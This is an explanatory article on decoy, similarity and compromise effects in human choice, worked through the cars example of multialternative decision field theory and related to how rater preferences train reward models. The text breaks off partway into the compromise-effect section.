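# Lateral inhibition between similar options and context effects in the human preference data that train reward models

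## Context effects in choice and the assumptions of reward models

A context effect is a change in how often people choose one option over another, caused by other options that are, or were, available. Psychologists and marketing researchers have documented several such effects, mostly with consumer goods. The effects matter for language models because developers train those models partly on human choices. People called raters read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give any answer a numerical score, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. If a rater's choice between two answers depends on a third, the reward model's scores might reflect which other answers were shown as well as how good each answer is.

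### Three effects in a choice among cars

Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (MDFT), describe a buyer choosing among cars that differ in driving economy and quality. In their theory, preferences build up over time as attention moves between attributes and options suppress one another. This suppression, called lateral inhibition, is strongest between similar options. The car example is useful whether or not the theory is right, because it defines each context effect.

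| Car | Economy | Quality | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | high quality, low economy |
| B | 3 | 1 | high economy, low quality |
| D | 0.5 | 2.5 | worse than A on both attributes |
| A′ | 0.85 | 3.2 | close to A and about as good |
| C | 2 | 2 | halfway between A and B |

Car A beats car D on both quality and economy, while car B beats D on economy but is worse on quality. Hardly anyone has a reason to buy D, but adding it to a choice between A and B leads more people to choose A. This is the attraction effect, which many writers call the decoy effect and some call the asymmetric dominance effect. D is the decoy, A the target and B the competitor. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the effect in 1982 and, as Roe and colleagues note, found it whether A was less popular than B, equally popular or more popular before D was added.

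Adding A′ has the opposite result, known as the similarity effect. A′ gives up a little economy for a little more quality, so people who like A tend to like A′ as well, and A′ draws more buyers from A than from B. In Roe and colleagues' illustration, 55% of buyers choose A from the pair and 45% choose B. Once A′ is added, the quality-minded buyers split evenly between A and A′, at 27.5% each, while B keeps its 45%. B is now the most popular car, although neither A nor B has changed. D and A′ are both similar to A, but only A′ is good enough to choose, so it lowers A's share while D raises it.

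In the compromise effect, C becomes more popular than either extreme when all three cars are on offer, even if buyers are evenly split in each pairing of A, B and C. The effect also appears when people see the set of three before any of the pairs, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because the larger set teaches buyers about the range of cars on the market.

The car example also applies to answers from a language model, with brevity in place of economy and thoroughness in place of quality. Answer A is long and thorough, B is short and less thorough, and D is similar to A but longer and leaves something out.

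### Independence and regularity

Each effect conflicts with a property that many theories of choice assume. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the property that the relative choice of two options does not depend on which others are available. In its weaker form, if people choose A more often than B from a small set, they also do so from any larger set that contains both. The strict form, which goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, requires the ratio of the two choice probabilities to stay the same whichever other options are available.

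The similarity effect violates both forms. The ratio of A to B falls from 55/45, about 1.22, to 27.5/45, about 0.61, so B overtakes A. If A′ is as popular as A, strict independence would require the three cars to share the market in the proportions 55 to 55 to 45, which gives A and A′ about 35.5% each and B 29%. B would have to lose more than a third of its buyers to a car that resembles the one they had already turned down.

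Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, make the same point with words. In their example, a model guesses a person's favourite pet, and people are evenly divided between "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" as a third answer should leave "dog" at one half, since "feline" only repeats "cat". Under IIA, with equal scores for the three words, "dog" falls to one third. They argue more broadly that human preferences over text cannot satisfy IIA, because almost any message has near-equivalents. This is a greater concern for text than for cars, since several samples from one language model will often be similar.

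Regularity is a different property, which holds when adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. The similarity effect is consistent with regularity, since A loses buyers and B gains none. The attraction effect violates it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 62% choose A, 36% choose B and 2% choose D. A's share has risen from 55% to 62% because an inferior car joined the set. This also violates strict independence, because the ratio of A to B has risen from 1.22 to 1.72. The weaker form still holds, because A led B both before and after. A compromise effect in which C takes 40% and each extreme takes 30% would violate independence, which requires a third each. It would not violate regularity, because C held 50% in each pair.

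The distinction matters for interpreting rater data because differences between people can break independence even when nobody's judgement depends on context. Suppose 55 buyers care about quality and regard A and A′ as equally good, while 45 care about economy and prefer B. Adding A′ to a choice between A and B changes the split from 55/45 to 27.5/27.5/45, even though every buyer's tastes are fixed. Xu and colleagues base their mathematical analysis on a population of this kind, with two types of people who each like one category of message. Fixed tastes cannot, however, produce an attraction effect. If each buyer has a fixed ranking of A, B and D, anyone who picks A from all three ranks A above B and would also pick A from the pair, so adding D cannot increase A's share. If A's share does increase, and the same sort of people made both choices, some of them judged A and B differently because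 D was there.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a model, usually starting with a language model that can already follow instructions. Given a prompt, the model generates two or more responses, which differ because it selects each successive piece of text partly at random. A rater then compares the responses and marks a preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a range of interfaces for collecting these preferences. In its early work on the Claude models, Anthropic had raters mark their preference between two responses on an eight-point scale, while image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures and record which one the user selects. Training seldom uses all of this detail, and even the eight-point ratings were reduced to a binary signal,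 with one response chosen and the other rejected.

Lambert cautions that the response labeled as chosen need not be correct, or even good; it is only "better relative to the alternatives shown". Yet the usual reward model has no input for those alternatives. It is typically a language model with an extra final layer, and it takes the prompt x and a single response y and outputs one number, r(x, y).

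In the last step the developers adjust the original language model, known in this setting as the policy, to earn a high reward on average. A common objective is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities for different responses have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. The penalty limits how hard the policy can chase the reward, but it does not correct the reward. If the scores favour a type of answer for a bad reason, this step makes the policy produce more of it.

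Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference of their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), a curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, it minimises the cross-entropy loss

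Loss = −Σ ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

summed over all labelled pairs. The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the choice the rater actually made. Treat the two cars as responses, and let raters prefer A in 55 of 100 comparisons. The loss is then smallest when r(A) − r(B) = ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Only this difference has meaning, because adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing.

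When raters see only pairs, their labels cannot be used to test independence directly, because no one has varied the set of options. They can be used to test a related property, which Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) call the product rule in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, a study of votes on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. If each answer has a single score, the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C. For example, if raters prefer A to B with odds of 55 to 45, and B to C with odds of 60 to 40, they must prefer A to C with odds of about 1.83 to 1, or 65% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared A and C. Luce's axiom also requires the odds between A and B to stay the same when a third answer is added. Data can therefore satisfy the product rule and still contain a decoy effect that shows up only in larger sets.

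### Several responses and the softmax

For a choice set Y with three or more responses, the natural extension is the softmax choice probability:

P(y | x, Y) = exp r(x, y) / Σ exp r(x, y′), with the sum running over every y′ in Y

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the chosen response, and with two responses the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, derives this form from Luce's axiom and uses it to compare one preferred response with several rejected ones. When raters rank the whole list, the Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of such choices, each made from the responses that remain. Developers can instead split the ranking into all the pairs it implies and train on those with the Bradley-Terry loss, so a pair in a training file may come from a screen that showed four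 answers. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

The softmax implies strict independence. Write Z(Y) for the sum in the denominator and leave out the prompt:

P(A | Y) / P(B | Y) = [exp r(A) / Z(Y)] / [exp r(B) / Z(Y)]

= exp(r(A) − r(B))

Z(Y) cancels, so the ratio is the same in every choice set that contains both A and B. Regularity also follows, because a new response adds a positive term to Z(Y), which lowers the probability of every response already in the set.

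The car example shows what happens when training applies the softmax to choices that break these rules. Scores fitted to the pair put A ahead of B by 0.20. Scores fitted to the set with A′, where the shares are 27.5, 27.5 and 45, put B ahead of A by ln(45/27.5), or about 0.49. The two fits rank A and B in opposite orders, even though the population of buyers is the same and each fit matches its own data perfectly. With the invented decoy figures of 62, 36 and 2, A's lead over B is ln(62/36), or about 0.54, more than double its lead in the pair.

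Replacing the softmax with another formula would not remove the difficulty, which comes from giving each response a score that ignores the rest of the set. Roe and colleagues discuss a broad class of models in which every option has one fixed value, and its probability of being chosen rises with that value and falls with the values of its rivals. All of these models must satisfy the weaker, order form of independence, which the similarity effect violates. *DeepHalo* (2026), a neural model of choice, relaxes the restriction by adding terms to an option's value that depend on which other options are present. A decoy effect is then a positive term added to A's value when D is in the set, and a compromise effect is a positive term added to C's value when both extremes are. A standard reward model amounts to the case in which every such term is zero.

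Whether this harms reward models in practice depends first on whether the labels carry context effects, and there is some reason to suspect they do. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists dependence on context and framing among the ways human preferences depart from the axioms that would justify a single score. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), which tests whether raters notice when researchers secretly swap their recorded choices, argues that the circumstances of labelling may shape the signal that enters RLHF. Neither claim establishes an attraction effect among written answers, which lack the two clear numerical attributes of the cars and which raters often see only in pairs.

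If the labels do carry such effects, training could turn them into reward, because the reward model scores each response on its own and so cannot represent a decoy's effect on a choice. If inferior copies appeared beside answers like A as often as beside answers like B, their influence could largely average out. But if one style of answer regularly appeared with weaker versions of itself, giving that style a higher score would lower the loss, and policy training would then favour it.

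## How decision field theory produces a choice

In decision field theory, a person's preference for an option usually starts at zero and changes at every step of deliberation, partly in response to the other options on offer. The option therefore has no fixed score of the kind a reward model gives. The theory describes this process with equations, so a reader can calculate by hand the effect of adding an option.

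### The two-option theory of 1993

Busemeyer and Townsend (1993), in *Decision Field Theory*, dealt with choices whose results are uncertain. Take a doctor who must choose between two treatments without knowing which of two diseases the patient has. One treatment looks better while the doctor thinks of the first disease, and the other looks better while the doctor thinks of the second. The theory adds up these momentary advantages in a single number P, which is positive when the balance favours the right-hand option and negative when it favours the left:

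P(n) = (1 − s) × P(n − 1) + [V_R(n) − V_L(n)]

V_R(n) and V_L(n) are the values of the two options at the nth moment of thought, and s is the rate at which earlier considerations fade. The doctor decides when P reaches a threshold, +θ for one treatment or −θ for the other.

Panchal's university lecture slides, *Module 13 Decision Field Theory*, show how the 1993 paper builds the theory from ordinary expected utility by adding one parameter at a time, each to explain some fact about behaviour. Random shifts of attention explain why the same person chooses differently on different occasions. The threshold explains why hasty decisions are less accurate, and a nonzero starting value explains why people can choose a familiar brand under time pressure but reject it after more thought. Busemeyer and Diederich (2002) explain in *Survey of decision field theory* that the name comes from the psychologist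 Kurt Lewin, whose "field theory" of personality included an account of inner conflict.

A single number can represent preference between two options, because whatever favours one counts against the other. With three options, each needs its own number, and the theory needs a rule for how those numbers affect one another. Roe and colleagues added both to the theory in 2001.

### Attention and valence

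Multialternative decision field theory (MDFT) begins with a value matrix, M, which has a row for each option and a column for each attribute. If the columns are economy and quality, in that order, car A might have the row (1, 3) and car B the row (3, 1). These numbers are one buyer's evaluations, so another buyer looking at the same cars may have a different matrix.

The attention weights W(t) specify which attribute the buyer is considering at step t. The weight is 1 for one attribute and 0 for the other, and attention can switch at the next step. Roe and colleagues set the probability of attending to quality at .45 and to economy at .43. The remaining .12 covers features outside the model, which enter as random noise. These probabilities serve the same role as importance weights in a static theory, since a buyer who cares more about quality thinks about it more often. In the 2001 paper,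 attention at each step is independent of the step before. Busemeyer and Diederich also describe a version in which attention tends to stay on an attribute for several steps.

Multiplying M by W(t) picks out the column the buyer is attending to. The contrast matrix C then compares each option with the average of the others. It has 1 on its diagonal and −1/(n − 1) everywhere else, where n is the number of options. The result is the valence, an option's momentary advantage or disadvantage:

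V(t) = C M W(t)

When the buyer thinks about quality with only A and B on offer, A's valence is 3 − 1 = 2 and B's is −2. Adding A′, with the row (0.85, 3.2), lowers A's valence to 3 − (3.2 + 1)/2 = 0.9.

| Attention on | A, from the pair | B, from the pair | A, from three | A′, from three | B, from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | −2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −2.1 |
| Economy | −2 | 2 | −0.925 | −1.15 | 2.075 |

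The valences in any set sum to zero, so the options cannot all have positive valences. They also depend on the set, since A's advantage on quality falls from 2 to 0.9 when A′ is added. This dependence is not itself a context effect, because the gap between two valences equals the gap between the underlying values multiplied by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of options. The factor is 2 for a pair and 1.5 for three options. It is the same for every pair of options in a set, so the contrast step scales all the gaps equally and favours neither A nor B.

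In the table, A and A′ also rise and fall together while B moves the other way. In MDFT, shifting attention produces this shared movement without any inhibition, and the shared movement produces the similarity effect.

### Memory and inhibition

Preferences accumulate according to a single equation:

P(t + 1) = S P(t) + V(t + 1)

P(t) lists the current preference for each option, and the feedback matrix S determines how much of it carries over to the next step. For the three cars, Roe and colleagues use these numbers:

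| New preference for | from old A | from old A′ | from old B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .94 | −.025 | −.001 |
| A′ | −.025 | .94 | −.001 |
| B | −.001 | −.001 | .94 |

The diagonal entries represent memory, meaning how much of an option's previous preference carries over to the next step, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. At .94, a consideration loses half its influence after about 11 steps. The off-diagonal entries represent lateral inhibition, which is 25 times stronger between the similar cars A and A′ than between either of them and B.

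Suppose a buyer choosing between A and B starts with no preference, thinks about quality twice and then thinks about economy twice. Without noise, the buyer's preferences develop as follows.

| Step | Attention on | Carried over for A | A's valence | New preference for A | New preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | Quality | 1.882 | 2 | 3.882 | −3.882 |
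| 3 | Economy | 3.653 | −2 | 1.653 | −1.653 |
| 4 | Economy | 1.555 | −2 | −0.445 | 0.445 |

At step 2, A keeps .94 × 2 = 1.88 of its earlier preference. B's preference of −2, multiplied by the inhibition of −.001, adds .002 to A's. A is still ahead after step 3, but B leads after step 4. The buyer has given the two attributes equal time, but the later thoughts count for more because memory fades.

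With only two options, the two preferences are equal and opposite, so inhibition from B has the same effect on A as a slightly better memory. A keeps .941 of its preference at each step instead of .94. Busemeyer and Diederich use this to reduce the two-option case to a single equation. Inhibition alone therefore cannot reverse a choice between two options. If the buyer starts from neutral, A's average lead over B has the same sign as its average advantage in valence, and inhibition changes only the size of that lead.

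With the 2001 parameters, A's lead over B settles at an average of about 1.4, with a standard deviation of about 11, so A is ahead only 55% of the time, the figure Roe and colleagues report. If inhibition between A and B were as strong as it is between A and A′, A would be ahead 56% of the time. A rater who compares two responses can still pick the one with the lower average valence, because attention fluctuates or because an earlier choice has left a preference in the starting state P(0). Inhibition between the two responses is not enough to make the rater pick that one more often than the other.

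A third option changes this, because the preferences no longer mirror each other. After one step of attention to quality, the three cars have preferences of 0.9 for A, 1.2 for A′ and −2.1 for B. The amount that A carries into the next step is

(.94 × 0.9) − (.025 × 1.2) − (.001 × −2.1) = .846 − .030 + .002 = .818

A's preference falls by .030 because A′ is both attractive and similar to A, and rises by .002 because B is currently unattractive. Inhibition from an option with a negative preference always raises its rivals' preferences, and it raises a similar rival's preference most. The theory's explanation of the attraction effect depends on this.

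Such small amounts matter because they recur at every step. Leaving B aside, if A and A′ receive the same steady valence, each preference settles at 16.7 times that valence without inhibition and at 11.8 times with inhibition of .025. If the valences are instead equal and opposite, so that whatever favours A counts against A′, the same inhibition raises the multiple from 16.7 to 28.6. Inhibition between two similar options thus shrinks what they have in common and magnifies the difference between them.

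### Where the idea came from

Theories of vision use lateral inhibition for the same purpose. Cells in the eye that respond to light also suppress their neighbours. A cell on the bright side of an edge has some neighbours on the dark side, which suppress it less, so it responds more strongly than a cell in the middle of the bright area. The edge looks sharper than it is, and people see faint light and dark stripes beside it, called Mach bands, that are not in the image. Roe and colleagues cite this edge enhancement as a model for their theory and replace distance across the eye with distance between options on attributes such as economy and quality.

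Their other precedent is the competitive neural network, a computer model in which units representing competing interpretations inhibit one another. Stephen Grossberg developed such networks, and James McClelland and David Rumelhart used one in 1981 to explain how people recognise letters. Busemeyer and Johnson (2003), in *Computational models of decision making*, note that inhibition helps these networks gradually settle on one option.

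Both precedents make the mechanism plausible, but neither shows that people use it to choose cars. Busemeyer and Johnson also cite recordings from monkey and human brains, in which activity for each possible action builds up noisily until the activity for one action reaches a threshold. These recordings support the accumulation part of the theory, but they do not test whether inhibition is stronger between similar options, the assumption that matters most for context effects.

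### How inhibition depends on distance

Roe and colleagues represent each option as a point in a space whose dimensions are the attributes. The inhibition between two options depends on the psychological distance between their points. It must be symmetric, so that A inhibits B as much as B inhibits A, and it must weaken as the distance grows. They mention an exponential curve as one possibility but leave the form of the function open.

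In practice the authors assigned the inhibition values by hand. In straight-line distance on the economy and quality scales, A is 0.25 units from A′, 0.7 from the decoy D and 1.4 from the compromise car C. The authors give all three pairs the same inhibition of .025, and give A and B, which are 2.8 units apart, .001. In another example, they lower a decoy's quality from 3.00 to 1.50, .75 and .50 and reduce its inhibition with A from .025 to .008, .003 and .001. The last drop in quality is a third as large as the one before it, but the inhibition falls by a slightly larger factor, so no single exponential function of quality fits these numbers.

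This freedom makes the theory harder to test. Berkowitsch (2014), in *Modeling Inconsistencies in People's Preferential Choices with Sequential Sampling Models*, gives the unspecified distance function as one reason researchers had not compared MDFT with rival models by estimating its parameters from data, and later authors have disagreed about what should replace it. Testing the theory on written responses is harder still, because they lack the ready-made attributes of the cars. Researchers must first decide which attributes raters attend to and how far apart two answers are on each, and different decisions would give different amounts of inhibition for the same pair.

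The strength of inhibition also has an upper limit. At each step, S multiplies the preference that A and A′ share by about .94 − .025 = .915 and the difference between them by about .94 + .025 = .965. These factors are eigenvalues of S, and the theory requires every eigenvalue to be smaller than 1 in size, so that old preferences fade unless new valences renew them. If inhibition between A and A′ were .07, the second factor would be 1.01, and a tiny early difference would grow forever with no further reason to prefer either car. With memory at .94, inhibition between two such options must therefore stay below about .06.

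Not all of the paper's examples meet this condition. Roe and colleagues use a memory of .95 and inhibition of .09 between similar options in a set of simulations where buyers decide in their own time, which gives a factor of 1.04. The simulated buyers still reach a decision because the process stops once a preference is strong enough. Until then, differences between similar options reinforce themselves, so these simulations differ from the stable model in more than how they stop.

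### When deliberation stops

Preferences could keep changing indefinitely, so the theory needs a rule that turns them into a choice. Under the fixed-time rule, something outside the person, such as a car dealer losing patience, sets the moment of decision, and the person chooses whichever option has the highest preference at that moment. Under the threshold rule, the person deliberates until the preference for one option reaches a set level, then chooses that option. The fixed-time rule fits better when a rater must answer before a timer runs out, and the threshold rule fits better when a rater submits each label when ready.

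The fixed-time rule gives a choice probability for every deadline. With the 2001 parameters, A beats B about 51% of the time after one step, 53% after ten steps and 55% in the long run. A choice after one step depends almost entirely on which attribute comes to mind first. Later choices average over many thoughts, so A's slight advantage shows more clearly.

The threshold rule also predicts how long a decision takes. Busemeyer and Johnson work through a choice between a certain value of 0.40 and a gamble that yields 0.96 or nothing with equal probability, worth 0.48 on average. As they raise the threshold from 0.2 to 8, the decision takes longer and the probability of choosing the gamble increases. A low threshold suits decisions in which a mistake matters little. It also models an impulsive person or a rater in a hurry.

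For larger sets of options, Roe and colleagues add a second threshold below zero and discard any option whose preference falls to it. They simulated 1,000 people choosing among 2, 7 or 12 options, each with 12 attributes, and placed the lower threshold closer to zero when there were more options. With 12 options, the simulated people discarded an average of eight after considering only two attributes. They used a quarter of the available information with 12 options and 89% with two. This matches the finding that people screen a long list quickly and compare a short one carefully. The simulation used no inhibition, so the screening comes entirely from the thresholds.

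### Older models as special cases

Several earlier theories are special cases of MDFT. If every entry of S is zero, attention is constant and there is no noise, MDFT ranks the options exactly as the classic weighted additive model does, which multiplies each attribute by its importance and adds up the results. Car A scores (.43 × 1) + (.45 × 3) = 1.78 and car B scores 1.74, so a buyer who follows this model always chooses A. The 55% in MDFT comes from the same values and weights, but the buyer's attention moves between the attributes instead of combining them.

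With perfect memory, no inhibition and a fixed deadline, decision field theory reduces to the choice model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the value of each option varies randomly and the person takes whichever is highest at the time. Busemeyer and Townsend (1992) derive further special cases of the two-option theory in *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory*. If old preferences do not fade, the equations become Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in memory experiments. If there is no randomness and the response is immediate, the theory reduces to expected utility.

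Thurstone's model connects MDFT to the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. In a choice between two options at a fixed time, the probability of choosing A depends on A's average lead divided by the standard deviation of that lead. If the standard deviation were the same for every pair, only the difference between the two options' scores would matter, as in Bradley-Terry, though with a normal curve instead of a logistic one. In MDFT, the standard deviation is smaller for similar options because they gain and lose together as attention moves, so a small average lead can produce a large majority. One score per response cannot capture this, even when raters see only pairs and there is no inhibition.

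However, MDFT needs inhibition to violate regularity. Busemeyer and Diederich point out that it obeys regularity whenever the off-diagonal entries of S are zero. Without inhibition, shifting attention can still change the relative popularity of A and B when a third car is added, but the new car cannot raise the share of either.

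## Which context effects lateral inhibition explains

Without lateral inhibition, MDFT obeys regularity, so it needs inhibition to explain the attraction effect, which violates regularity. It also needs inhibition to explain the compromise effect, but for a different reason. The similarity effect occurs without inhibition, and inhibition weakens it. Roe and colleagues derive all three effects from the same equations, and *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, which presents a later rival theory, credits MDFT as the first theory to account for them together.

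### Attraction: a poor car lifts its neighbour

Take a buyer who is choosing among A, B and the decoy D, and who thinks about economy and quality equally often. A is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 on average, B is also worth 2, and D is worth (0.5 + 2.5)/2 = 1.5. Each car's average valence is its own value minus the mean of the other two:

A: 2 − (2 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25

B: 2 − (2 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25

D: 1.5 − (2 + 2)/2 = −0.5

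In the pair, A and B had average valences of zero, so D has raised both by the same amount.

A and B first differ at the next step, when the preferences feed back through the matrix S. D's preference is now −0.5 and its link to A is −.025, so D adds (−.025) × (−0.5) = .0125 to A. The link between D and B is weak enough to ignore. A's average preference rises to (.94 × 0.25) + .0125 + 0.25 = 0.4975, while B's rises to (.94 × 0.25) + 0.25 = 0.485. D also falls slightly further than it would without A, because A's positive preference inhibits it.

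The gap between A and B is tiny at first, but it grows with every step. The averages stop changing when the 6% of preference that fades at each step equals the amount coming in:

.06 × P(A) = 0.25 − .025 × P(D)

.06 × P(B) = 0.25

.06 × P(D) = −0.5 − .025 × P(A)

In matrix form this is (I − S)P = V, where I is the identity matrix and V holds the average valences. The solution is as follows.

| | A | B | D |
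|---|---|---|---|
| Average valence | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Final average preference without inhibition | 4.2 | 4.2 | −8.3 |
| Final average preference with inhibition | 9.2 | 4.2 | −12.2 |

At each step A gains 0.25 from its own valence and 0.025 × 12.2 = 0.305 from D, so more than half of its support comes from being similar to a worse option. A's average lead over B grows from 0.4 after 10 steps to 4.8 after 100 and finally to 5.1, so the theory predicts a weaker attraction effect under time pressure.

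Busemeyer and Diederich solve this case in general. Write a for memory, b for the inhibition between A and D, and c for the average valence that A and B share, so that D's average valence is −2c. A's final lead over B is then

c × b × [2(1 − a) + b] / [(1 − a)(1 − a − b)(1 − a + b)]

With a = .94, b = .025 and c = 0.25, this comes to 5.1. The lead is zero when b is zero, and for any positive b it grows in proportion to c, which measures how bad D is. If D stayed at a fixed distance from A, making it bad enough would therefore push A's share towards 100%. The variables b and c are separate quantities in the formula, but in the car example D cannot get much worse without moving further from A, which reduces b.

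Attention fluctuates around these averages, so B still wins sometimes. With attention split equally, Roe and colleagues predict that adding D raises A's share from 50% to 69%. If attention slightly favours economy, adding D raises A's share from 45% to 65%. A milder decoy at (0.5, 3), which matches A on quality, raises A's share from 55% to 65%. When Roe and colleagues set inhibition to zero, A's share is 55% with or without D.

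Correlated movement between A and D matters much less here. When Roe and colleagues raised the noise variance tenfold, which swamps the shared effect of attention, the attraction effect still appeared, though it took longer to build up. *A Dynamic Neural Network Model of Multiple Choice Decision-Making*, an earlier network version of the theory, also derived the decoy effect from lateral inhibition.

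These equations require only that D be close to A and have a clearly negative preference, so the theory also makes predictions for decoys that A does not beat on every attribute.

### Moving the decoy

The strength of the attraction effect depends on how bad the decoy is and how strongly it inhibits A. Both change in Roe and colleagues' example, where the decoy's quality falls while its economy stays at 0.5. The first two columns and the last column of the table below are theirs. The columns between them follow from their parameters and show the average amounts that the decoy eventually adds to A and B at each step.

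| Decoy's quality | Inhibition with A | Decoy's average preference | Added to A per step | Added to B per step | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | .025 | −5.0 | .125 | .005 | 65% |
| 1.50 | .008 | −15.9 | .127 | .016 | 63% |
| 0.75 | .003 | −20.9 | .063 | .021 | 58% |
| 0.50 | .001 | −22.4 | .022 | .022 | 55% |

Between the top two rows, inhibition falls by two thirds but the decoy's preference becomes three times as negative, so the decoy helps A about as much. After that, inhibition falls faster than the decoy's preference worsens, so A gets less help. In the bottom row the decoy is very unattractive, but it is no more strongly linked to A than to B. It helps both equally, and A's share returns to what it was when A and B were the only options. In MDFT, a terrible option therefore doesn't shift the choice between two good ones if it resembles neither. Roe and colleagues cite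 1991 experiments by Timothy Heath and Subimal Chatterjee and by Douglas Wedell in which the effect shrank and disappeared with distance.

The decoy's effect also depends on which attribute makes it worse than A. A range decoy has A's quality but worse economy, which widens the range of economy among the options. A frequency decoy has A's economy but worse quality, which puts one more car below A on quality, A's stronger attribute. Huber, Payne and Puto found in 1982 that range decoys had the larger effect.

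MDFT explains this by the decoy's distance from B. If A is at (1, 3) and B at (3, 1), a range decoy at (0.5, 3) is 3.2 units from B, while a frequency decoy at (1, 2.5) is only 2.5. The frequency decoy therefore has a stronger link to B and raises B's preference more. In their simulations, Roe and colleagues set the inhibition between either decoy and A at .09, and the inhibition with B at .003 for the range decoy and .02 for the frequency decoy. A decoy with a preference of −10 would add 0.9 to A at each step in both cases, but it would add 0.03 to B as a range decoy and 0.2 as a frequency decoy. Both kinds raised A's share whether A was initially unpopular or popular, and the range decoy raised it more.

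The order of the two effects follows from the geometry, but their sizes depend on inhibition values that were set by hand. These values do not fully follow the theory's rule that inhibition is weaker between options that are further apart. The range decoy is further from B than A is, yet the inhibition between the decoy and B is three times as strong as that between A and B.

### Similarity: two cars share the same moments

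The similarity effect comes from attention switching, which moves A and A′ together and B the opposite way. If the buyer has mostly been thinking about quality just before deciding, A and A′ are both well placed, but the buyer can choose only one of them. If the buyer has mostly been thinking about economy, B has no close rival. Usher and McClelland (2004) write in *Loss Aversion and Inhibition in Dynamical Models of Multialternative Choice* that options that rise and fall together "share the same opportunities for choice".

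A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose three options have equal average preferences and normally distributed fluctuations. The buyer chooses B when B leads both of its rivals at once, and the probability of that is

P(B) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

where ρ is the correlation between B's lead over one rival and its lead over the other. If the three preferences fluctuate independently and equally, ρ is 1/2 and B's share is one third. If A and A′ move in perfect step, B leads either both or neither, so ρ is 1 and B's share is one half. A and A′ then divide the other half. No option has become better or worse on average, and no option has inhibited another.

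Roe and colleagues' predictions lie between these extremes. When A′ is added to the pair, A's share falls from 55% to 33% and B's only from 45% to 43%, leaving 24% for A′. If A′ has slightly more economy and slightly less quality than A, B also overtakes A, by 40% to 30%. Under the threshold rule, B gets 35% and A 25%.

The effect requires the two main attributes to drive the decision. With ten times the noise variance, A's share is 36% and B's is 30%, so adding A′ no longer reverses their order. Unrelated considerations now move A and A′ separately, so the two cars are no longer favored at the same moments.

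In MDFT, lateral inhibition weakens the similarity effect. Roe and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when they set every inhibitory link to zero, and they state that "lateral inhibition impedes the similarity effect". They kept inhibition in these predictions only so that the same assumptions would apply to all three effects. A common summary of MDFT mistakenly attributes the similarity effect to inhibition, with A and A′ suppressing each other because they are alike and B winning because nothing suppresses it.

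When the preferences for cars A and A′ are both negative, inhibition between them raises both, so the summary's assumption that inhibition always lowers preferences is wrong. Inhibition shrinks the swings the two preferences share and enlarges the differences between them. This lowers their correlation, ρ, and B loses part of its advantage.

The summary is more accurate for Usher and McClelland's alternative model. Preferences in that model cannot fall below zero, so inhibition never raises a preference, and stronger inhibition does add to B's advantage. Even in that model, A and A′ compete more with each other only because attention makes both active at the same time.

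### How a rival turns into a decoy

Roe and colleagues show how a similarity effect becomes an attraction effect by holding the third car's quality at 3.2, just above A's, and gradually reducing its economy. At an economy of 0.85, the third car is the rival A′. At 0.55, it is what marketing researchers call an inferior decoy, slightly better than A on quality but so much worse on economy that hardly anyone wants it. When A and B are the only options, the ratio of A to B is 1.22.

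| Third car's economy | A | B | Third car | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 33% | 43% | 24% | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 42% | 8% | 1.19 |
| 0.65 | 57% | 40% | 3% | 1.43 |
| 0.55 | 61% | 38% | 1% | 1.61 |

The top row shows a similarity effect, with A behind B. In the bottom two rows A's share is above 55%, so adding the third car attracts buyers to A and violates regularity. At an economy of 0.75 the two tendencies almost cancel, and the ratio is close to its value in the pair. An experimenter who tested only that car would find hardly any violation of independence, even though attention and inhibition were both affecting the choices.

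Joel Huber and Christopher Puto ran an experiment of this kind in 1983. As they made the inferior option more competitive, it took choices from A but hardly any from B. Roe and colleagues count this as support for their predictions, since B's share changes by only 5 points in the table while A's changes by 28.

If raters behaved in the same way, they would choose a long answer over a short one less often when an equally good near-copy of the long answer was also shown, and more often when the near-copy was visibly flawed. The direction of the bias would depend on the quality of the near-copy, so similarity alone would not be enough to predict it.

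Most applications of MDFT have used only two attributes, which is too few for written answers. In *Extending MDFT-RNN to Multi-Attribute Decisions*, Tate, Venable and Fries replace the usual distance with one that covers many attributes and use it to calculate the entries of the matrix S, which keeps its original form.

### Compromise: inhibition without a change in the averages

With equal attention, A, B and the middle car C all have an average value of 2 and an average valence of zero. S multiplies only zeros, so every average preference stays at zero. Inhibition therefore cannot raise C's average as it raises A's in the attraction effect.

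The valences at each moment even work against C.

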